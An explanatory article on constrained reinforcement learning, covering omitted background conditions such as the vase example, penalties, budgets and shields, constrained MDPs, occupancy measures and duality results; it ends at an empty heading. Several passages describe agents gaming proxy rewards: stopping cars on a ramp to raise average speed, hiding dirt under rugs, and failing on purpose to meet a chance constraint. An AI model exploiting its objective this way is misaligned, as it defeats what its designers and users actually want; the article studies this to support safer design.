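# Constrained reinforcement learning and the conditions a reward leaves out

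## What a reward leaves out, and three ways to put it back

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to score as highly as it can on one measure while keeping one or more others within limits. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limits. The score represents the task, such as trips completed or boxes moved, and the limits cover harms people don't want to accept for the sake of the task, such as collisions and breakages.

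In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot in a room, the positions of the robot and the furniture) and chooses an action, such as moving one pace north. The surroundings then change to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance. Training gradually changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

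The agent does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, and most set-ups shrink the later ones by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 7.29 if it arrives at the fourth step and 5.90 if it arrives at the sixth, so discounting gives an agent a higher return for reaching the reward sooner.

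The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The state must therefore include everything from the past that still matters. For example, if it matters whether a vase is intact, the state must record that.

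The reward expresses all of the agent's aims as a single number. The assumption that one number is enough for any task is called the reward hypothesis. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the hypothesis could be true and still be of little help to an engineer, because the right reward function may not have a simple form. For complex behaviour, they write, it may lie "beyond the reach of human intuition".

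### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a reward that leaves something out. A designer rewards a robot only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot will probably knock it over.

To see why, suppose the reward is 10 for delivering the box, with γ = 0.9. The straight route goes through the vase and takes four steps, for a return of 7.29. The route around the vase takes six steps, for a return of 5.90. Since the reward has no term for the vase, a well-trained agent goes straight. It would do the same if a sleeping cat were there instead, or if the detour reduced the return by only a hundredth as much, because it chooses the higher return however small the difference. Amodei and colleagues describe such an objective as implicitly expressing "indifference" to the rest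 of the environment, which is exactly right here, since two runs that differ only in what happened to the vase have the same return.

Researchers have since built many versions of this room. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses a small grid with a vase on the shortest path to the goal, where people want the agent to take the longer path around it. In a simulated room in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), the agent that follows the specified reward walks over the vase. These toy rooms are designed to make the failure easy to see, and they don't show how often a real robot would break things.

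Indifference can also do more damage than the vase example suggests. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the world as a set of attributes that people care about and that compete for shared resources. The agent's objective mentions only some of them. They prove that if the objective always rises with the attributes it mentions, and the optimisation converges, then every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The vase is broken only because it happens to be in the agent's way, whereas in this model the agent takes resources from every unmentioned attribute because a mentioned one could use them.

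Nobody would need to warn a human porter about the vase. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains why a machine would need the warning by comparing reward functions to contracts. Both leave gaps, but culture and law fill the gaps in a contract with implied terms, and nothing similar does this for a reward function. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) says that a complete contract with a machine would have to specify a correct action and a correct reward for every possible situation, which it calls practically infeasible.

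A background condition is something a designer takes for granted when stating a goal and so leaves out of the reward, such as "Do not break the vase." *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that the same box-moving robot should not scratch the furniture or bump into humans, and the list of such conditions has no obvious end.

### Penalty, budget, shield

Once the designer has noticed the vase, the most direct remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty w from the reward for each broken vase. In the room above, the vase breaks at the second step, so the penalty is discounted to 0.9w. The route around the vase becomes better once w exceeds about 1.54, so a weight of 2 is enough to save the vase.

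The penalty saves the vase in that room, but a longer way round requires a larger weight. If the way round takes ten steps, it returns only 3.87, so the weight has to exceed about 3.80, and a robot with a weight of 2 goes straight through. A very large weight can also fail. If the floor is slippery, even the six-step route might carry a one-in-twenty chance of brushing the vase at the second step. Once w exceeds about 131, the expected penalty is then larger than anything the robot can earn by delivering the box, and the best policy is to stand still. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe both failures in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writing that an agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. They add that no formula turns a safety requirement into the correct weight in advance, so the designer has to train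 the agent and see how it behaves.

Another remedy leaves the reward unchanged and adds a constraint. The designer counts broken vases in a separate cost function and sets a budget, say one broken vase in a thousand runs. They then rule out any policy that exceeds the budget, however high its return, and choose the remaining policy with the highest return. The same budget works in both the room with the six-step detour and the room with the ten-step detour.

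OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for constrained reinforcement learning, illustrates the contrast with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine at the start, and if trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and training raises the fine until the car meets it, so the designer doesn't have to guess how large the fine should be.

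The third remedy is a shield, a component that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation, whatever the policy has learned. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes this as enforcement at run time. When the robot is beside the vase and its policy proposes a step onto the vase's square, the shield substitutes a step to the side. The main downside, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), is that somebody has to supply at least an approximate model of when an action is unsafe.

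A budget of one broken vase in a thousand runs permits that one breakage. A shield is meant to prevent violations at every step, but it is only as reliable as its model's predictions. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for heating and cooling buildings, where the aim is cheap, low-carbon operation and the requirement is that every zone stays within its comfort band. A limit on average discomfort over an episode allows single steps to exceed it. Enforcing a limit at each step requires a prediction, because the requirement applies to temperature, which the controller changes indirectly by setting valves and dampers.

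### Misweighted and missing conditions

All three remedies depend on the designer having noticed the vase. A background condition that someone has written down can still be misweighted, which means it counts for too little or too much against the reward. The vase penalty of 2, for example, was too small in the room that needed 3.80. A condition is missing if the specification includes it in neither the reward nor a constraint.

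Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) draw a similar distinction in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, and their experiments give some idea of how much it matters. They wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulated settings (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on them, and scored the results by the intended reward. Four of the nine were cases of what they call misweighting, where the faulty reward covers the same concerns as the intended one but weights them differently. Only one of those four, which penalized lane changes too little, produced a policy that did badly by the intended reward, compared with four of the other five.

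Two of those four rewards left out a concern altogether. The insulin reward included the patient's health but not the cost of treatment. One of the pandemic rewards covered health and the economy but not political cost. Larger neural networks trained on that reward learned to impose restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. It also meant strict rules when the public could see little sign of infection, which the researchers think is likely to cause unrest. When they instead kept political cost in the reward but gave health too little weight, the intended reward did not fall.

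Nine hand-made cases cannot establish a rate, and it would be easy to construct a misweighting that ends in disaster. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because even an underweighted term pushes the policy in the right direction, while a missing term has no effect on it.

A constraint can help with misweighted conditions. A designer who knows about the vase but isn't sure her penalty for breaking it is right can instead state how many breakages she will accept. That is easier to judge than how many deliveries a vase is worth. She can still set the limit wrong, but anyone can read the number and dispute it.

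It is much less clear that a constraint helps with missing conditions. Someone has to write the cost function, and one that counts only broken vases will miss other damage. Amodei and colleagues made this point about penalties. An agent might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such harm. Identifying them all is just as hard when the designer uses constraints instead. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". This has the form of a constraint, but the difficulty is in defining "common-sense". They also float the idea of a limited budget of impact on the surroundings, which would cover both vases and sockets if anyone could define impact satisfactorily. Ray and colleagues, who argue for constraints,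 acknowledge the complaint that constraints only move the specification problem somewhere else.

### Proxies

Even conditions that designers remember to state are hard to capture in a reward or cost function, because these functions are computed from things a machine can measure, and people seldom care about those things for their own sake. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about, and the two can diverge when the proxy is optimised. Pan and colleagues note that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise than the real thing. For example, a recommender system is given watch-time to optimise because nobody can measure well-being directly.

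The last part of the definition matters most. In the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues, the aim was short commutes and the proxy was high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway with little disturbance to the others, which served both the aim and the proxy. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer slowed down, so average speed rose, but the average commute also got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck there. The proxy looked sound until the agent became good enough at maximising it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

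The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy reward misspecified when it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a simple example of a sensor reward that fails this test. In a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin, a robot can either carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The reward is a sensor's count of the squares that do not look dirty. Over twenty random layouts, a hand-written policy that only covers dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor, and a policy that carries dirt to the bin scored 23.9. The covering policy disposed of no dirt, while the carrying policy disposed of 3.6 patches on average. A network trained on the sensor reward in a single layout covered two patches and delivered none to the bin.

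Osei then added a cost for each rug the agent used and for any dirt still in its grip at the end, and mixed demonstrations of proper cleaning into the training. The new agent used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. But Osei had designed the gap and knew both ways to exploit it before writing the cost, and designers usually don't have that knowledge. In the room with the vase, a designer might count breakages with a camera that looks for shards on the floor. The robot could then break the vase and still satisfy the constraint on every run by pushing the shards under the carpet.

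The problem can remain even when nothing is left out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people do, and finds conditions under which maximising its values can still end in catastrophe by human standards. This raises two questions about constrained reinforcement learning. Does a separate constraint capture a left-out condition better than a penalty added to the reward? And what happens when the constraint is itself only a proxy for what people care about?

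## The constrained Markov decision process

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the standard mathematical model of a reward with limits. It adds one or more cost functions, c₁ to cₘ, to an ordinary Markov decision process and sets a budget for each, d₁ to dₘ. The notation here follows *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

Like the reward, a cost function gives a number for every state and action. For the vase, the number is 1 at a step that breaks a vase and 0 at every other step. The total cost of a run adds these numbers up in the same way as the return G:

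Cᵢ = cᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γcᵢ(s₂, a₂) + γ²cᵢ(s₃, a₃) + …

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The problem is to find the policy π that does the following:

maximise E[G | π] subject to E[Cᵢ | π] ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m

E[G | π] is the expected return, the average return over all the runs the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. A policy is feasible if it satisfies all m inequalities. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

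An optimal policy may cause avoidable damage up to the limit of a budget that the designer meant as an allowance for accidents. In the room with the vase, the straight route returns 7.29 and the six-step detour returns 5.90. Suppose the budget is one broken vase in a thousand runs, with every breakage counted as 1 and no discount. The best feasible policy takes the detour in 999 runs out of a thousand and goes straight through the vase in the other one, because this raises the average return by about 0.0014 compared with always taking the detour.

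Discounting the cost causes a different problem, because later damage counts for less. With γ = 0.9, a vase broken at the twentieth step counts for only 0.135, so a budget of 0.001 would allow about seven such breakages in a thousand runs. Discounting may be reasonable for rewards, but breaking a vase late does as much damage as breaking it early. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the cost its own discount factor, which the designer can set close to 1. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, consider runs of fixed length and don't discount the cost at all.

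### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The best feasible policy seems hard to find because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent reaches all the others. If the numbers of states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known, one can avoid this difficulty by describing a policy by how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, rather than by what it does in each state.

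The occupancy measure ν(s, a) is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state s taking action a:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γP(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + γ²P(s₃ = s, a₃ = a) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. On the straight route through the vase, with γ = 0.9, the four steps have shares of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729, and the remaining 0.6561 is the time after delivery. The robot earns its reward of 10 at the fourth step, and 10 × 0.0729 is 0.729, exactly a tenth of the return of 7.29. The same holds for any policy and any reward:

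(1 − γ) × E[G | π] = the sum over all s and a of ν(s, a) × r(s, a)

Replace r with cᵢ and the formula gives the expected cost. Both quantities are therefore plain weighted sums of the shares.

The shares can't be just any numbers, since an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. For every state s, they have to satisfy

Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ × Σ ν(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

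where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum on the right runs over every state s′ and action a′ that might lead to s. Any set of non-negative numbers that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. The CMDP then becomes a matter of choosing the shares to maximise the weighted sum for the reward, while keeping the weighted sum for each cost at or below (1 − γ)dᵢ.

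Every line of this problem is linear in the unknown shares, so it is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. For a robot that can move in four directions on a five-by-five grid with one vase, the problem has 50 states (25 positions, each with the vase intact or broken), 200 unknown shares and 50 equations. Each additional condition adds one line.

Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show how to turn the answer back into a policy. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability ν(s, a) divided by the total share of s. This policy depends only on the current state. Remembering the whole run would not improve the agent's results, because every policy that uses memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same shares, and so the same expected reward and costs.

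The method needs the transition probabilities and a list of all the states. A robot that sees through a camera has neither, so researchers instead learn a policy by trial and error and enforce the budget during training, usually by adjusting a penalty weight.

### A two-state example

Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. On the right, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which counts as a credit. The budget is 0, and the discount factor is also 0, so only the first step counts. Szepesvári uses a second reward with a lower limit instead of a cost with an upper limit, which is equivalent once the sign is reversed.

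Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75. Let x be the share of all runs in which it starts on the left and moves right. The expected reward is x + 0.25, and the expected cost is x − 0.25. Since the budget is 0, x can be at most 0.25, which gives an expected reward of 0.5. The best policy on the left is therefore to move with probability 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 and stay with probability 2/3.

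Suppose the agent may not randomise. If it always moves, it earns 1, but its expected cost of 0.5 exceeds the budget. If it always stays, it is well within the budget but earns only 0.25, half as much as the randomising policy.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Here the budget falls between the costs of the two deterministic policies, so the agent has to mix them to use exactly the whole budget. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that with M constraints, there is an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one would. With a single budget, a robot therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. This need to mix raises the question of whether any fixed penalty could produce the same behaviour.

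The solution also depends on where the runs start. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best policy stays there with probability 1/3. If it starts on the left with probability 0.9, the best policy stays with probability 8/9. The agent on the left has the same options in each case, but its best choice depends on how much credit other runs earn on the right. A policy computed for a starting probability of 0.75 goes over the budget when the probability is 0.9, with an expected cost of 0.2.

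This can happen without credits. A cleaning robot might visit many homes, half of which have no vase. A budget of one broken vase in a thousand runs, averaged over all the homes, allows two in a thousand in the homes with a vase. If the owner then sends the robot to a street where every home has a vase, it may break twice as many as the budget allows, without any change in its policy.

Tercan and Ozay study this sensitivity. If an old policy's expected cost from each starting state is known, it is easy to check whether the policy still meets its budget, since reweighting those costs gives the new expected cost. Finding how much return the old policy now gives up is harder, because it normally means solving the problem again. Tercan and Ozay derive upper bounds on the best possible return under any new starting distribution. The bound that was tightest in their numerical comparison requires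 solving the CMDP only once, for the original distribution. In the two-state example, this bound is 2(1 − q), where q is the probability of starting on the left, and it is exact when q is at least 0.5. They also mention a more thorough solution, in which the policy depends on where the run started, but this requires solving a separate problem for each starting state, which isn't practical when there are many.

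### Policies that don't roll dice

A randomised policy can be hard to defend. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that chooses at random what to show each customer, and points out that self-driving cars raise the same questions about accountability and explanation. It would also be awkward to explain to the owner of a broken vase that the robot broke it because of a one-in-a-thousand random draw. So a designer might reasonably insist on a deterministic policy.

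This makes the problem much harder. Even deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so a method that was always fast would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that have no known fast method. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) established the connection to one of these, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, and Szepesvári gives a short version of the argument.

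The Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be hard, can be described using a building with N rooms and one-way doors. The problem is to decide whether a tour can start in the first room, pass through every other room exactly once, and come back. The building becomes a decision process if each room is a state and each door is an action. The agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the first room, and the discount factor is ½. A deterministic policy always uses the same door out of a given room, so it either comes back to the first room every k steps, for some fixed k, or never comes back. Its return is 1/(1 − ½ᵏ) if it comes back and 1 if it doesn't.

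If we now add a lower and an upper bound on the return, both equal to 1/(1 − ½ᴺ), the return must be exactly that value, which is 16/15 for four rooms. A deterministic policy achieves this only if it comes back after exactly N steps, having visited every room on the way. A feasible deterministic policy therefore exists only if the tour does. A randomised policy may reach the same average by mixing short loops with long ones, and we can check efficiently for such a policy with the linear program.

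*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds nearly optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time. It works for budgets on expected cost, budgets that must hold with certainty, and budgets that the running total of cost may not exceed at any point during a run.

### What the budget applies to

So far the budget has applied to the average cost, but Wachi and colleagues describe seven ways to formulate a limit. These differ in whether they limit an average or a probability, and whether they apply to a whole run or to every step.

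Two robots in a crockery warehouse show why the choice matters. Robot A breaks one plate in every tenth run. Robot B breaks nothing in 999 runs out of 1,000, but in the other it pulls down a rack and breaks 100 plates. Here c(sₜ, aₜ) is the number of plates broken at step t, and C is the undiscounted total for the run. The last two columns of the table show the lowest limit each robot would meet.

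| Kind of limit | Formula | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ d | d = 0.1 | d = 0.1 |
| Probability of exceeding a budget | P(C > d) ≤ α | α = 10%, for d = 0 | α = 0.1%, for d = 0 |
| Conditional value at risk | CVaR(C) ≤ d | d = 1, for the worst 1% of runs | d = 10, for the worst 1% of runs |
| Limit at every step | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ for every t | dₜ = 1 | dₜ = 100 |
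| No violation, with certainty | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | d = 1 | d = 100 |

**Expected total cost.** The basic CMDP limits this quantity, which doesn't distinguish the two robots. It is still the most common choice, with 22 of the 46 entries in Wachi and colleagues' table of representative work. One reason is that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so methods designed for one also work for the other.

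Limiting an average works well for things that add up, such as electricity use or wear on the floor, but it is a poor way to prevent a house fire, because many runs without a fire can offset one run with a fire. Safety proofs for this kind of limit are easy to misread for the same reason. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries during learning stays within the budget. That probability is over the learning process, and the budget still applies to the expected cost, so a single run can exceed it, as the paper notes.

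A limit on the **probability of exceeding a budget**, also called a chance constraint, is closer to how people talk about accidents. For example, it can require that at most one run in a thousand breaks anything. With a single vase, this is the same as a limit on the average number of broken vases, because that number is either 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of a breakage. The two limits differ when more than one thing can break, or when a violation can last for several steps.

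Suppose a robot drives onto a wet floor in 1% of runs and stays there for ten steps each time. The probability of a violation is 0.01, but the expected number of steps on the wet floor is 0.1. Since the probability can't exceed the expected number of steps, a designer who wants a probability of at most 1% can guarantee it by limiting the expected number to 0.01. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation. It rules out this robot, even though the robot meets the 1% requirement. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead train directly on limits such as the probability of a collision during a run. They tested the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, though they acknowledge that the practical version doesn't meet all the assumptions of their proofs.

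A chance constraint doesn't measure how bad a violation is. It favours robot B, which has accidents a hundred times less often, and the rack makes no difference. Once a robot has broken one plate, the run already counts as a failure, so the constraint gives the robot no reason to be careful with the others.

A constraint that permits some failures can lead a policy to fail on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one step and two options. Giving up costs nothing and always fails, while trying costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the designer requires success in at least 25% of runs, the lowest-cost policy gives up half the time. It therefore fails in three runs out of four, when always trying would fail in only two. Similarly, a robot that is permitted to break one vase may break it on purpose if doing so lowers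 its cost.

Schmid and colleagues propose counting running costs only for successful runs, so that giving up no longer saves anything. They argue that the battery a crashed drone saved doesn't matter. In their simulation of a delivery robot that had to succeed at least 60% of the time, the standard policy sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy. The new policy averaged 19.7 units of energy on successful deliveries, against 21.8 for the standard policy, at the risk of failures that use a lot of energy. The method is meant for violations that can't be undone, unlike an office being at 26 °C when it should be at 23 °C, where the building can recover and the energy used in the meantime still matters.

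Chance constraints are also harder to work with. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) explains that whether a policy is feasible depends on how its costs are distributed around the budget, so a small error in the model can push enough runs over budget to change whether the policy counts as feasible. Adding information to the state can sometimes turn the problem back into an ordinary CMDP. Schmid and colleagues note that a yes-or-no marker for whether a violation has happened is enough if the limit is on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. When the violation is breaking a vase, the state already contains this marker, because the vase stays broken. With a budget of three broken plates, the state has to include the number broken so far.

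**Conditional value at risk.** CVaR is the average cost over the worst runs, for example the worst 1%. If α is the fraction of runs that count as the worst, the formula is

CVaR(C) = the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α

where η acts as a dividing line between ordinary and bad runs, and the second term measures how far the bad ones go beyond it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes replacing the expected cost with a measure like this to account for rare, severe events. Jiang and colleagues use a simpler relative, which limits the average amount by which runs go over the budget, E[max(C − d, 0)].

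CVaR is the first limit in the table under which the fallen rack counts against robot B. It suits conditions where both the chance and the size of an accident matter, which probably includes most conditions about property. But it is still an average, so a disaster much rarer than α has little effect on it. A robot that destroys 10,000 plates once in a million runs has a CVaR of 1 over the worst 1% of runs, the same as robot A.

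A **per-step limit** expresses a condition that applies separately at each step. For example, a driver has to keep to the speed limit now, even if they drove slowly this morning. The limit dₜ can change from one step to the next, as the speed limit does along a road. Some versions require the limit to hold at each step only on average, and others require it to hold with certainty.

Per-step limits work poorly for harm that accumulates, because a limit of one broken plate per step allows a thousand broken plates in a thousand steps. Wachi and colleagues show that setting each step's limit to whatever remains of the total allowed for the run solves this. If the run allows three broken plates and the robot has broken two, the limit for the next step is one. On this basis they treat per-step limits as the more general form, with limits on the total as a special case. However, the designer can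 no longer write the limit down in advance as a number, because it depends on what the robot has done so far, and the robot has to keep track of how many plates it has broken.

The strictest limit requires every possible run to stay within the budget. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty, where a limit on average use could still leave some drivers stranded. Unlike in the basic CMDP, the agent needs memory here, because whether it has enough charge for a detour depends on how much it has already used. Wachi and colleagues note that such limits usually make an agent safer and lower its reward. They also note that methods for keeping an agent safe while it learns are typically built on per-step limits that hold with certainty, whereas most methods for total cost aim for safety only after training. An agent trained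 with one of the total-cost methods could therefore still break the vase while it is learning.

If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, all five kinds of limit are equivalent. The robot can average zero broken plates only if it never breaks any, and then the probability of a breakage, the CVaR and the cost at every step are also zero. The choice between formulations therefore matters only if the designer is willing to accept some harm.

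In a random world, the designer often has to accept some risk of violating the constraint. On the slippery floor, where even the long way round has a one-in-twenty chance of brushing the vase, a budget of zero rules out every policy that delivers the box, so the robot stands still. If a visitor might bump into the robot and push it onto the vase, standing still isn't feasible either, and the problem has no solution. In Schmid and colleagues' example with two options, no policy succeeds more than half the time, so a designer who demands certain success gets no policy. People who say "never break the vase" know that accidents happen and are asking for care. A budget of zero is stricter than that, while a small positive budget is less strict, because the optimal policy may take as much risk as the budget allows.

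## When a penalty can replace a constraint, and when it cannot

If a designer could always find a penalty weight that produced the same behaviour as a budget, she wouldn't need constraints. She could subtract the weighted cost from the reward and use ordinary reinforcement learning. For limits on expected cost, a theorem comes close to guaranteeing that such a weight exists, but it concerns only the value of the best policy and doesn't show how to find the weight.

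### The zero duality gap

With one cost and a budget d, the penalised score of a policy π at weight w is

L(π, w) = E[G | π] − w × (E[C | π] − d)

Subtracting d inside the brackets shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. It does ensure that a feasible policy, whose expected cost is at most d, has a score at least as high as its return. The highest score that any policy reaches at weight w is therefore an upper bound on P, the best return among feasible policies. This bound varies with the weight. If D is the lowest bound over all weights, D − P is the duality gap.

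Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that D = P if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every budget with room to spare (Slater's condition). The theorem allows any number of costs, each with its own weight, and the agent may choose any policy, including a randomised one.

Changing a policy changes its return and cost in complicated ways, and optimisation problems of that kind often have a gap. The proof that there is none here uses occupancy measures. For any two policies, there is a third whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs, so its expected return and expected cost are also the averages of theirs. If we plot every policy as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected return on the vertical axis, this averaging means the points fill a region without dents. Finding the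 best policy at weight w amounts to sliding a line of slope w upwards until it is about to leave the region. Because the upper edge has no dents, for any budget there is a line that touches the edge at that budget, and its slope is the weight in the theorem.

In the room with the vase, the straight route returns about 1.39 more than the detour and breaks one more vase, so if return is plotted against expected breakages, mixtures of the two routes lie on a line with a slope of about 1.39. The earlier threshold of 1.54 was for a discounted penalty, but here each breakage counts in full. With a budget of one broken vase per thousand runs, the best feasible policy returns about 5.906, and the highest penalised score at a weight of 1.39 is about the same.

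The theorem holds only if randomised policies are allowed. In the two-state example of the previous section, the randomised policy earned 0.5 and the best feasible deterministic policy earned 0.25. The lowest bound is 0.5, so ruling out randomised policies leaves a gap of 0.25 between the bound and the best feasible policy.

### A budget of zero

The theorem doesn't cover a budget of zero broken vases, because it requires a policy that stays strictly under the budget, and a robot can't break fewer than zero vases. But if the numbers of states and actions are finite and a safe policy exists, any large enough penalty weight selects exactly the policies that the constraint would, which is a stronger result than the theorem's.

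To see why, note first that the penalised problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so some deterministic policy is optimal, and there are only finitely many of those. At least one is safe. (If a safe policy randomises, the agent can pick one of its actions in each state and stick to it, since none of them can lead to a breakage.) Let G* be the best return among the safe ones. An unsafe deterministic policy with return G and expected cost C scores less than the best safe one as soon as

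w > (G − G*) / C

Each unsafe deterministic policy has its own threshold. There are finitely many of these policies, so a penalty weight above the largest threshold makes all of them worse than the best safe one. Randomised policies can't do better, because the occupancy measure of a randomised policy is a weighted average of those of deterministic policies, and its score is the same average of their scores. If the average includes any unsafe policy, the score falls below that of the best safe policy.

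On the slippery floor, for example, a budget of zero and a weight above 131 both make the robot stand still.

The argument can fail when the agent has infinitely many options. Suppose a robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, earns √x, and breaks the vase with probability x. A budget of zero requires it to stay still. With a penalty of weight w, its best speed is 1/(4w²), which is never zero, so no finite weight is equivalent to the constraint. A large weight may still be good enough in practice, since a weight of 5 leaves a 1% chance of a breakage and a weight of 50 leaves a 0.01% chance.

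### When every policy ties

Even when the theorem applies, the right weight may not lead to the right policy. At a weight of 1.39 in the room with the vase, going straight, taking the detour, and every mixture of the two have the same score, so a robot that breaks the vase on every run scores as well as one that breaks it once in a thousand runs. With a slightly lower weight the robot always goes straight, and with a slightly higher one it always takes the detour, so no weight makes it prefer the mixture that the budget calls for.

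This hardly matters here, because a robot that always takes the detour is within budget and gives up only 0.0014 of return. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where it matters a great deal. An agent moves between a base and two regions it has to monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

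The solution is to choose between the two available actions by tossing a fair coin at every step. The agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places. It can't spend more than a third at the base, because it must spend the other two thirds in the regions.

Suppose we turn this into a single reward by giving the agent 1 for each step at the base, w₁ for each step in region 1 and w₂ for each step in region 2. A bonus for time in a region works the same way as a penalty for time away from it. The table shows how an agent behaves if it maximises its average reward.

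| Weights | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returns to the base every second step | The regions share half the time, so at least one gets less than a third |
| One equal to 1, the other lower | Avoids the region with the lower weight | That region gets no time |
| One above 1 and higher than the other | Stays in the region with the higher weight | The other region gets no time |
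| Equal and above 1 | Stays in whichever region it enters first | The base and the other region get no time |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Every policy scores 1 per step |

In the fourth row, an agent that picks its region by a coin toss at the start of each run would meet both requirements on average across runs. But in each run it would neglect one region completely and spend no time at the base. With weights of (1, 1), the right policy is optimal, as the theorem requires, but so is a policy that never visits region 2. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues remark that these weights provide no information about how to find the right policy.

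They also explain why such ties should be common. A penalised problem always has a deterministic solution, but a constrained problem often has only randomised ones. At the right penalty weights, both solutions must be optimal for the penalised problem, so they must tie whenever the constrained problem requires randomising.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each of the three with equal probability, Alice breaks even whatever she does, so she might as well always play rock. But Bob could then switch to paper, and only the even mixture protects her once he can respond. Similarly, a penalty distinguishes the right policy from others only if its weight can respond to what the agent does, as it does in Lagrangian methods.

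The designer could also avoid the tie by giving the agent a memory. A patrol that spends one step at the base, two in region 1, one at the base and two in region 2 gives each place exactly a third of the time without random choices. If the state included the agent's position in this patrol, a reward for following it would be enough. But the designer would first have to work out the patrol, which means solving the problem herself.

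### Dents in the trade-off curve

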